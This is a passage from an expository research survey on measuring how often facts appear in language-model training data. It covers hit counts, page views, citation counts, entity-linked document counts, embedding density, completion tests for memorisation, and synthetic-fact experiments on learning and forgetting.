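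Collecting hit counts by program will soon become harder. Deshmukh and colleagues got their figures through a Google service that lets software send queries. According to Google's *Custom Search JSON API* page, the service no longer accepts new customers and will close on 1 January 2027. In *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, Google offers existing customers a replacement that covers up to 50 websites, and asks anyone who needs the whole web to register their interest. Program and browser counts were not interchangeable even before this change. Kilgarriff found that many program counts were one-eighteenth of the browser counts.

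### What an exact count would still miss

Even if Google reported the exact number of pages on each topic, the topic with the most pages might not have the most training text. Developers discard most web pages before training, and the share they discard varies by topic.

Kilgarriff's figures show this on a small scale. Kilgarriff and a colleague had built a German web corpus for linguists, using the same kinds of cleaning and deduplication that AI developers now use. Of the 30 German words tested, the table gives the six for which the article prints results. The Google figures are the lowest and highest of six searches with different filters.

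| Word | Google hits | Documents before cleaning | Documents after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bislang* (so far) | 11.6–24.4 million | 239,000 | 90,000 |
| *besuchte* (visited) | 3.8–10.5 million | 82,000 | 18,000 |
| *gerufen* (called) | 3.7–7.1 million | 67,000 | 27,000 |
| *verringert* (reduced) | 3.5–6.9 million | 52,000 | 16,000 |
| *brach* (broke) | 2.3–4.4 million | 45,000 | 20,000 |
| *Stirn* (forehead) | 0.6–3.4 million | 32,000 | 11,000 |

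Ranked by the midpoints of their Google figures, the six words are in the same order as in the uncleaned corpus. Cleaning the corpus moves *besuchte* from second place to fourth, behind *brach*, which had about half as many Google hits. Six words are a very small sample, but they suggest that even a good measure of the web can be a worse measure of the text that remains after filtering.

Website owners also block crawlers from some kinds of text more than others. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the robots.txt files of the sites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Of the text that C4 takes from its largest sources, 25.9% came from sites that fully blocked OpenAI's crawlers in April 2024. The share was 13.3% for Anthropic's crawlers and for Common Crawl's, and 1.0% for Google Search, so nearly all of this text could still add to a Google hit count. Across the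 three full datasets, which include small sites, the share blocked for at least one AI developer or web archive was much lower, at 5% to 7%.

Restrictions had grown most sharply on news sites. Among the largest sources in the three datasets, sites with nearly 45% of the news text blocked at least one of these crawlers, compared with 3% a year earlier. This matters for sports results because many of them appear in newspapers. Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 7% to 11% of the text from the largest sources would be restricted by April 2025. But robots.txt is a request that crawlers can ignore, and blocking a crawler does not delete what it has already collected. Most of the restrictions date from after the middle of 2023, so a model may well have been trained on an old match report from a site that now blocks its developer. The gap between hit counts and training text is probably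 wider for recent events.

A search today also counts pages written after the model's training ended. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl, so it contains no pages about games played in 2023, even if Google reports many. Training sets differ from one another, so no hit count can match them all. C4 draws on 15.9 million web domains and Dolma on 45.2 million, but only 10.1 million domains appear in all three of C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb. Hit counts don't include the licensed, printed and synthetic text that developers add, either.

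Language can distort the comparison in either direction. A search for the English name of the Finnish women's basketball league misses pages that use only the Finnish name. A search for the Finnish name finds them, but a language filter like the one in *Olmo 3* may have kept them out of the training text. Search engines also cover some countries better than others. Thelwall attributes this to the history of the web and the way crawlers follow links, not to deliberate choice.

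A search for a name can match pages about something else. For example, pages about the Indian Premier League, a cricket competition, match a search for "Premier League". A search for one form of a name also misses the others, so *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), a study of how models learn to compare countries, adds together the counts for "U.S.A.", "United States" and other variants. Even an exact phrase can match by accident. Keller and Lapata point out that search engines ignored punctuation, so "hungry prey" would match a page on which one sentence ends with "hungry" and the next begins with "Prey".

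Most importantly, a hit count covers a whole topic rather than a particular fact. There may be thousands of pages of fixtures, ticket offers and betting odds, none of which gives the score of the final. A single page that lists every past final with its score would do more to help a model pass the simple question test. A more specific query helps a little, but anyone who includes the score in the query must already know it.

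### Wikipedia page views

Page views are exact and easier to obtain than a reliable hit count, but they measure how often readers opened an article rather than how much people wrote about its subject. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used them in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, assuming that subjects with many readers are also discussed often on the web.

To test this, they built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They drew facts at random from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as a film, "director" and a person's name. They turned the facts into questions using a fixed template for each of 16 relations. They measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, which a user can look up without knowing the correct answer.

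Mallen and colleagues gave the questions to ten models of the time, without web search. For almost every relation, the models were correct more often on questions about popular subjects. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and whether the answer was correct ranged from about 0.1 for the weakest model to about 0.4 for the best, a version of GPT-3. The correlations would be higher for averages over many questions, because a single answer can only be right or wrong. Still, page views leave most of the variation in correctness between questions unexplained.

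Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, the 20-billion version 16%, and the best GPT-3 model 19%. Current models are far stronger, so these percentages are out of date. The researchers' interpretation was that larger models can reliably store facts about less popular subjects, which implies that no fixed number of page views can separate known from unknown facts for all models. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) nevertheless uses a fixed number to collect examples of models guessing. Citing Mallen and colleagues, it excludes every subject with more than 1,000 page views as likely to be memorised.

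Page views did not predict accuracy when the answer was easy to guess. For questions about which country something belongs to, accuracy was high and did not rise with popularity, apparently because names often indicate the country. When asked for a colour, models tended to give the most common answer, such as red. Correct answers to such questions are weak evidence of training coverage.

Despite these limits, page views were useful. Mallen and colleagues built a system that looked up a Wikipedia passage only when the subject's page views were below a threshold. The system improved accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. Looking up a passage for every question would have been worse, because a misleading passage could cause the model to answer wrongly about a popular subject it already knew.

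Newer models also appear to be more familiar with popular names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measures familiarity as the average log-probability a model gives to a name's tokens. Averaging keeps long names from scoring low merely because they have more tokens, a weakness of Deshmukh and colleagues' measure. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between familiarity and page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. A model can be familiar with a name without storing any particular fact about its owner, so this result measures familiarity with a topic rather than the ability to answer questions about it.

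Wikipedia page views are least helpful for obscure topics, where users most need a proxy for training coverage. Many of these topics have no article, and those that do may get a burst of readers because of a death or a television series, long before or after the training text was collected.

### Citation counts

The usual outside measure for academic papers is the number of later papers that cite them. One advantage over page views is that a citation normally repeats the authors, title and year, so the number of citations is close to the number of documents that state those facts.

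Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Nineteen of the papers did not exist. A fully correct reference scored 2, a real paper with some wrong details scored 1, and an invented paper scored 0. References with more citations than the median of 818 averaged 1.25, and the rest averaged 0.73. This comparison is partly circular because invented papers have no citations, so they presumably counted in the lower group.

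The 81 real papers provide a fairer test. Niimi measured how similar each generated reference was to the real one and found that similarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. For papers with fewer citations, it often got the first author, year and title right but made up other details.

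GPT-4.1 chose the papers itself, which limits what the result can show. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier research in which models favoured highly cited papers even more than human authors do, so Niimi's sample probably contains few of the obscure papers a specialist would ask about. The prompt also allowed only references in the response, so GPT-4.1 could leave a field blank but could not reply that it knew of no suitable paper.

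The number of citations a paper needs probably also differs between models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models the same requests for references. GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its references and Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8%. Both models had the same literature to cite, so citation counts alone cannot explain the fivefold difference.

Citation counts did not distinguish hallucinated answers from accurate ones in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), a set of model answers to questions about papers on language processing. The papers behind both kinds of answer had almost the same distribution of citation counts. The likely reason is that the questions covered more than bibliographic details. The title of a paper with a thousand citations appears in a thousand documents, but many of them contain little or nothing about what the paper found.

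## Measuring density in the training data itself

Hit counts, page views and citation counts all describe a whole subject or paper. Researchers who have a model's training text can instead count the documents likely to state a particular fact. Hit counts and other outside proxies are unlikely to predict the model's answers better than this direct count does, so its accuracy gives a rough upper limit for theirs.

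### Counting documents that join a question to its answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known counts of this kind in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used factual questions with short answers, such as where the poet Dante was born. A document that mentions both Dante and Florence probably gives the answer, so they counted the training documents that mention both.

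Kandpal and colleagues used *entity linking*, in which a program finds names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a database of people, places and things. A plain word search would have miscounted, because some documents call Dante "Alighieri" and others use Florence as a woman's name. They ran the program over five text collections totaling 2.1 terabytes, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it.

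They then linked the entities in the questions and accepted answers in the same way. They took the most common entity among the accepted answers and paired it with the question entity that shared the most documents with it. The number of documents the pair shares is the question's *relevant document count*.

To check the method, they read one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. So a count of 100 may include only about 33 documents that give the answer.

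Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. The pattern also held for the GPT-Neo models and for a second set of questions, Natural Questions. Larger models did better too, and on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

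These accuracy figures are now out of date, and so is a forecast that Kandpal and colleagues based on them. They extended a straight line through the results for the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is almost seven orders of magnitude larger than the largest model they had tested, and the estimate depended on developers continuing to train models in the same way.

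They also counted the documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, and at first these single-entity counts gave a similar curve. But among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents, the counts had no relation to accuracy. They tracked accuracy elsewhere only because common entities tend to share more documents with other entities. A hit count for a sports league is also a single-entity count, so it is likely to fail in the same way for the rarest facts.

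### Deleting the documents

To check whether questions about rare facts are harder for some reason other than rarity, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people had answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions do not seem harder in themselves. The comparison is indirect, because finding an answer on a page is a different task from remembering one.

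Retraining gave better evidence that a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many relevant documents it was trained on. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted all their relevant documents, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on what remained. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few relevant documents, but the second did much worse than the first on questions that had many. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general and probably explains a small part of the drop.

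This experiment is also the only part of the work that shows what happens when coverage falls to roughly zero. Everywhere else, Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions with a count of zero, because a zero was probably a linking error. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the entity counts for newer open models and also drops zeros, partly for the same reason. The accuracy curves therefore compare low coverage with high coverage and cannot show how a model behaves when it has none.

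A search tool can make up for thin coverage. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy improved most on rare facts and ended up higher on them than on common ones. A more realistic search tool also helped most with rare facts, although it was somewhat better at finding passages about common ones.

### Searching open training data

Entity linking is slow, so many later researchers have counted exact strings instead. A common method uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a program can count them by finding the first and last, which it does by repeatedly halving the list. For the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open training set, finding each end takes about 40 halvings. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025)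 report in *QuCo-RAG* that Infini-gram, a search tool built on suffix arrays, answers queries over 4 trillion tokens in milliseconds.

Much of this research uses the OLMo models because the Allen Institute publishes their training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) indexed the complete training data of OLMo 3 with infini-gram and counted how often each of 2,000 entities appears under any of its known names. OLMoTrace, another search tool, retrieves training documents that share wording with a model's output. A match helps show what the training text contained, but it does not show that the document caused the output.

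The link between counts and accuracy has held up in these newer models. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the probability of a correct answer rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. The pattern holds across languages and appears early in OLMo's training. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses a stricter count that requires both entities to appear in the same sentence, not just the same document.

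How often a question's wording appears in the training data is a much weaker guide. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often short token sequences from questions appear in RedPajama, and tested whether these counts could separate right answers from hallucinations by models trained on it. On general knowledge questions, a randomly chosen question that the model answered correctly had a higher average count than a randomly chosen one it got wrong only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better guide.

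One of their sample questions shows why. It asks which two authors wrote the *Communist Manifesto* and gives its publication date. The sequence "Published on Feb" occurs about 12,800 times in RedPajama, but those passages need not mention Marx or Engels. Still, adding the counts to the model's own probabilities raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open, though the NQ-Open results varied widely between runs.

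Min and colleagues' system looks up a source when counts in the training text show that a question names a rare entity, or that the model's answer joins two entities that never appear together. With OLMo 2 models, its rate of exactly correct answers was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than that of the best competing systems. It also improved models whose training data are secret, including versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, by up to 14 points.

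Borrowing counts from an open corpus in this way is reasonable because large corpora resemble one another. Kandpal and colleagues compared relevant document counts for TriviaQA questions across their five collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. But TriviaQA questions often concern facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, so these correlations are weaker evidence for a Finnish basketball score, which might appear twice in one corpus and never in another.

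### Confidence and abstention

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the lowest levels of coverage. They searched OLMo 2's pretraining data for entity names and wrote multiple-choice questions about entities whose names appear often and entities whose names appear exactly once. They added questions about events after the model's release, which it cannot have read about. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter version. Guessing would score 25% in the first row.

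| | Frequent entities | Entities named once | Events after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92% | 68% | 44% |
| Repeated answers that agree with the most common one | 97% | 82% | 79–80% |
| Correct judgements of whether its own answer is right | 92% | 67% | 53–55% |

A single mention seems to help a good deal when the model only has to recognise the answer, but the questions being compared also differ in difficulty. Ye and colleagues kept a question about later events only if three OLMo 2 models had failed an open-ended version of it every time, which selected for harder questions. The largest model still chose the right option on 44% of them, presumably because it could rule out some of the others. The count of mentions can also be too low, because Ye and colleagues searched only for exact names.

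In the second row, agreement was only about three percentage points lower for events with no coverage than for entities named once. A user who ran the stability test by repeating a question could hardly tell these two cases apart.

The third row is only weak evidence that the model can judge its own answers on material from its training. The model answered 92% of questions about frequent entities correctly, so it would have scored 92% by always judging its answer right. Doing the same for entities named once would have scored 68%, slightly better than the model did. For later events, always judging the answer wrong would have scored 56%, also slightly better than the model did. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has this ability and that it collapses on new material, but they acknowledge that they did not account for the imbalance between right and wrong answers.

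*It's All Training* (2026) compared coverage with abstention directly. A team from the AI company Pleias and several universities trained models only on synthetic text, most of it derived from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. One in five of the factual training questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply, so the models had practice in abstaining. The team then asked its largest model about various subjects. The model abstained on 20% of subjects whose articles were in the source material and on 67% of 600 subjects whose articles were not.

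At these rates, a refusal multiplies the odds that an article was missing by 0.67/0.20, or about 3.4, and an answer multiplies them by 0.33/0.80, or about 0.4. If the chance was 50% beforehand, a refusal raises it to 77% and an answer lowers it to about 29%. A refusal is useful evidence about this model, though well short of proof. Articles on other subjects may also have mentioned some of the 600, so a missing article does not always mean missing coverage.

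OLMoE, which was trained on ordinary web data, abstained on only 7% of the same 600 subjects. When it answered, 81% of its checkable claims were right, compared with 62% for the Pleias model. This suggests that the web data covered many of these subjects, though OLMoE may also be less inclined to abstain in general. Abstention rates can also depend on how abstention is defined. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test about invented concepts, counts replies as abstentions when the model treats an unfamiliar term as a misspelling.

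A model's stated confidence may depend on training text that has little to do with the question. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) retrieved two sets of ten training texts for each answer, one sharing words with the question and answer and the other with the request to state a probability. They estimated each text's influence by comparing how training on it would change the model with how training on the model's own confidence statement would change it.

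Texts about the subject had more influence in about 59% of comparisons for the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, but in only about 44% for the 13-billion version. The larger model may therefore have learned how people express confidence without learning when it is justified, which would help explain why stated confidence was so uninformative in the league study. Xia and colleagues warn that individual influence estimates are noisy, so these averages are more reliable than any single comparison.

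### Density as nearness between texts

Counting treats a document as either relevant or irrelevant. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, measured training density as a matter of degree. They used an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get nearby vectors. The density around a question q is then

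density(q) = (1/n) × [K(d₁) + K(d₂) + … + K(dₙ)],

where n is the number of training texts and dᵢ is the distance from the question to text i. The *kernel* K turns each distance into a score that shrinks as the distance grows. A standard choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(d) = exp(−d²/2h²), in which the *bandwidth* h sets how fast the score shrinks. Statisticians call this method *kernel density estimation*.

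Suppose the training data has four texts, at distances of 0.5, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.4 from the question, and the bandwidth h is 0.5. Their scores are 0.61, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.02, so the density is 0.79/4, or 0.20. Adding an exact copy of the question, with a distance of 0 and a score of 1, raises the density to 1.79/5, or 0.36. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the nearest of the original texts would score less than 0.00001, so the density without the copy would be close to zero.

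Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with 1,000 of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each one three times. They mixed different combinations of paraphrases and exact copies into about 100,000 other exam questions, then *fine-tuned* Llama 2 7B (trained it further for a short time) on each mixture.

Both density and accuracy rose for the 1,000 questions. Paraphrases raised the odds of a right answer, and exact copies raised them more, by a factor of about 1.9 in the regression. Density reliably predicted accuracy (p < .001, where p is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong by chance if none existed). The method can therefore detect near copies of a test question, which is useful for checking whether a test has leaked.

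A test of broader coverage was inconclusive. Kirchenbauer and colleagues removed the fine-tuning questions from one subject area at a time. This lowered density around the test questions in that area, but accuracy changed only slightly and inconsistently, and removing the mathematics questions had a surprisingly large effect on biology accuracy. Llama 2 had presumably already learned much about every subject in pretraining, and the test did not remove any pretraining data.

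For pretraining data, they measured a different outcome. *Perplexity* shows how poorly a model predicts a text. If the text has T tokens and the model gives the actual token at position t a probability of pₜ, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)/T).

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction but not necessarily better knowledge, because a false sentence in familiar wording can also have a low perplexity.

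Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested Pythia 6.9B, which was trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. They cut this data into about 3.5 billion overlapping 50-word segments. For each text they tested, they found the 1,000 nearest segments and randomly sampled 10,000 others. The table shows whether perplexity fell as the density of the nearest segments rose, and whether it fell as their average distance from the text shrank. OpenOrca is a varied collection of questions with reference answers.

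| Text the model had to predict | Higher density nearby | Shorter distance to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Random segments of the Pile | Perplexity fell (p < .001) | Perplexity fell (p < .001) |
| MMLU questions | No effect (p = .95) | Perplexity fell (p < .001) |
| Correct answers to MMLU questions | Perplexity fell (p = .001) | Perplexity fell (p = .002) |
| OpenOrca questions | Perplexity fell (p < .001) | Perplexity fell (p = .001) |
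| OpenOrca answers | No effect | No effect |

The training texts nearest to a passage carry information about how well a model predicts that passage, but the result depends on how one summarises them. For MMLU questions, density and distance lead to opposite conclusions even though both describe the same nearby texts.

With the random sample, segments of the Pile that had a higher density of sampled texts around them tended to have slightly higher perplexity, the opposite of the expected trend. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that a text fairly close to a random collection of others is not especially close to any particular text.

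This causes trouble for the total density, which combines the two groups according to their share of the data:

density(q) = (1,000/n) × near + ((n − 1,000)/n) × random.

When n is 3.5 billion, the nearest segments have a weight of about 0.0000003, and the random sample has a weight of almost exactly 1. If the near density is 0.6 and the random density is 0.02, the nearest segments add only 0.0000002 to a total of about 0.02. Because the informative part is negligible in the total, Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported the two parts separately. An exact sum over all 3.5 billion segments would have the same problem at a bandwidth of 0.5, because billions of distant texts would each add a little. A much smaller bandwidth would remove their contribution, but the measure would then detect little besides near copies.

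### Why similar text may not help

A year before *LMD3*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested whether models do better on tasks that resemble their training text, in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*. They used Pythia 6.9B with the Pile, and two models from the T5 family with C4. They compared six measures of similarity with performance on BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult tasks. Because they tested 30 correlations, they set the significance threshold at p < 0.0017, and none met it. The closest was a correlation of −0.67 (p = .005) between performance and how much a task's word pairs differed from those in C4. Within individual tasks, questions that closely resembled some training document were no easier than the rest.

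Similarity to the training text did predict performance when only the language of the task changed. On two tasks, Pythia did better in English, the language closest to its training text, than in translation. One of these tasks was to decide whether a forum post was about bicycles or theoretical computer science. When Yauney and colleagues then asked the model whether the post was written before or after noon, it did no better than chance, even though the posts were just as similar to the training text.

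This example suggests how to reconcile the three papers. Text can resemble a question without containing its answer, and some questions have no answer in any text. Kandpal and colleagues counted only documents that mention the answer, which is probably why their measure predicted accuracy when general similarity did not. Yauney and colleagues also say they "do not disprove the similarity hypothesis". Their tasks may all have been about equally similar to the training data, and they tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters.

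Later writers sometimes cite Kandpal and colleagues and *LMD3* for more than either tested. The engineer behind the league study took both as evidence that training density is linked to accuracy on a topic. Zhang and colleagues describe the Kandpal finding as a decline in accuracy for entities that are rare in the training data, although counts of single entities failed to predict accuracy for the rarest pairs. In *LMD3*, accuracy clearly rose only when versions of the test questions were planted in the training data, and the test on ordinary pretraining data measured perplexity instead of accuracy. Neither paper tested whether plentiful text about a league helps a model work out the league's total playing time.

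### Asking a closed model to complete a text

When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders cannot make these measurements directly. They often use a *completion test* instead, giving the model the start of a text and checking whether it produces the rest word for word. A long and unusual passage is very hard to produce by chance, so an exact match suggests the passage was in the training data. The New York Times relied on this reasoning in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, which included an exhibit of 100 articles that GPT-4 had allegedly memorised.

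Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of several sizes on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for about 152,000 passages. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

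Near copies explain much of this. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found a slightly different version of each. They then applied a stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage. The share of passages that the new models completed fell to about 1%, and simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals made up more of what remained. They found no case of a model composing original prose that happened to match. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which tends to exist in many similar versions.

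A dishonest developer could also exploit this weakness by training on altered copies of a benchmark, leaving no matching text for an auditor to find. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that their models were very unlikely to have seen, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They produced up to 2,000 altered versions of each text, for example by replacing tokens at random or switching letters between upper and lower case. After fine-tuning on some of these sets, models could reproduce the original. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters did so for one text when every version had about half its tokens replaced.

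Successful completion is still informative. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025), a set of slides on the experiments, describes it as strong evidence that a passage was in the training data in the ordinary sense. For training coverage, it often doesn't matter whether the data contained the passage or a near copy, because both usually state the same facts. The difference matters far more in a copyright case, where someone may need to show which document the developer used.

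A model's failure to complete a text is much weaker evidence that the text was missing from its training data. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, tested the articles from the New York Times exhibit and found that by May 2024 the models no longer reproduced them exactly. They attribute the change to further post-training or output filters, neither of which would remove the articles from the training data.

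Their alternative is to hide one surprising word at a time and ask the model to fill it in. They use a small, older model to find words that are hard to guess from context, and count a passage as memorised if the larger model fills in at least two of them correctly. They tested this on passages from popular books and from books published after the models' cutoffs. When the method flagged a passage as memorised by GPT-4, it was right about 82% of the time, compared with 57% for ordinary completion. It still missed more than a third of the passages from popular books. On the newspaper articles, it did better than ordinary completion for GPT-4 but worse for GPT-3.5.

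These models are old, and the test's design may make the method look better than it is. Every unseen book was new and every familiar one was popular, so a model could have learned a character's name from reviews and plot summaries without training on the book. A publisher looking for copied text would count that as a false positive, but it would still correctly show that the model had learned about the book.

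## Experiments in which the training content is known

A completion test on a closed model leaves doubt because outsiders do not know what text the developer used. Researchers can remove this doubt by inventing facts and controlling how often a model trains on them, since other text is very unlikely to contain the invented facts. Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents from a real training set, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues planted test questions in a fine-tuning set, but in both experiments other text could still have supplied some of the same facts.

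### How many exposures a fact needs

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and working city. They turned these details into short biographies, trained small models on the biographies alone, and measured in *bits* how much the models stored. One bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question. Recording which of 300 equally likely universities a person attended takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and recording all of a person's details takes about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

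An *exposure* is one encounter with a fact during training, in any wording. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters could store the facts about just under 4 million of the invented people after 1,000 exposures and just under 2 million after 100.

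The largest of these models had only 0.5 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a well-trained model with 7 billion could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from their factual knowledge, cites a newer estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter and gives a range of 2 to 4. But it also cites a calculation that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. These estimates concern different bodies of facts, and they do not settle whether large models lack the capacity to store obscure facts.

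Other text in the training data can be a more immediate obstacle to learning facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, a model given 100 exposures stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures with the junk, it stored only about three-quarters as much as after 100 without it. Putting the same marker at the start of every useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. They compare the marker to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, which would let a model identify a source rich in facts. A model might therefore need fewer exposures to learn a score from a well-known reference site than to learn the same score from scattered blogs, and a hit count does not capture this difference.

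Varying the wording of the training text also helps models recall facts. In earlier work that Allen-Zhu and Li cite, models trained on one fixed biography per person could memorise each biography word for word but answer almost no questions about it.

A model's capacity to store knowledge can also change after training. People often reduce the precision of a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference to stored knowledge, but going to 4 removed more than half of the models' capacity. Two copies of a model can therefore get different questions wrong even though their training coverage is identical.

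### Forgetting between exposures

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from partway through pretraining. They resumed training on the original data, adding 120 passages of invented facts on subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times in identical wording, and forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases. The repeats were 100 training steps apart, or about 400 million tokens.

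After each step, Chang and colleagues measured the log-probability that the model gave to the correct ending of a test sentence. It jumped after each exposure, then sank as training continued on other text. They tracked the share of the gain that remained,

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ₀) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀),

where ℓ₀ is the log-probability before the first exposure, ℓ₁ is the peak after the last one, and ℓ(t) is the value t steps after that peak. R fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t. In the 7-billion model at the middle of its training, sentences from the identical repeats lost about 25 percentage points of their gain with each tenfold increase in t, and those from paraphrased passages lost about 21.

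Extending the line for identical repeats to zero suggests that the gain would vanish after about 100 billion tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and about 40 billion in the smaller one. Chang and colleagues infer a *learnability threshold*, a gap between exposures beyond which a model forgets each one before the next. With a threshold of 100 billion tokens, a fact would need about 100 evenly spaced mentions in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, which few scores in the Finnish women's league are likely to get.

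That figure is very rough, because training continued for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure and the line extends far beyond the data. The threshold also depends on the training setup. It shrank by a factor of dozens when Chang and colleagues processed a sixteenth as much text per step. They measured probabilities rather than answers, so they did not show when a model would state a fact. A strict threshold is also hard to reconcile with the multiple-choice results of Ye and colleagues, whose largest model did fairly well on entities named only once in its training data. Some of those answers may have been easy to infer, but larger models may also retain more from a single mention. In the OLMo experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model did.

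### Confident errors arrive with knowledge

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) examined what a model predicts about people who are not in its training data. They trained a model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies much like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. The model first learned how common each answer was overall. Its performance then stopped improving for a while before it began to learn facts about individuals. This plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about.

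Before that last stage, the model gave each university a probability that roughly matched how common it was, whoever the person was. If 300 universities were equally common, each would get about 1/300. Once the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who weren't in the training data. Its confidence was lower on average for these people than for those in the training data, but a reader who saw only the model's top choice would see a specific university in both cases.

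The model had no training in how to answer questions or when to abstain, so this experiment shows only what pretraining does. The model was also tiny, and none of the invented facts helped predict another. With real facts, a Finnish surname makes a Finnish birthplace likely, so a large model can often be right about someone it has never read about. The general pattern, that more exposures lead to more storage and that confident errors accompany knowledge, seems more likely to carry over to large models than any exact number of bits or exposures.

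### Teaching a model to guess or to refuse

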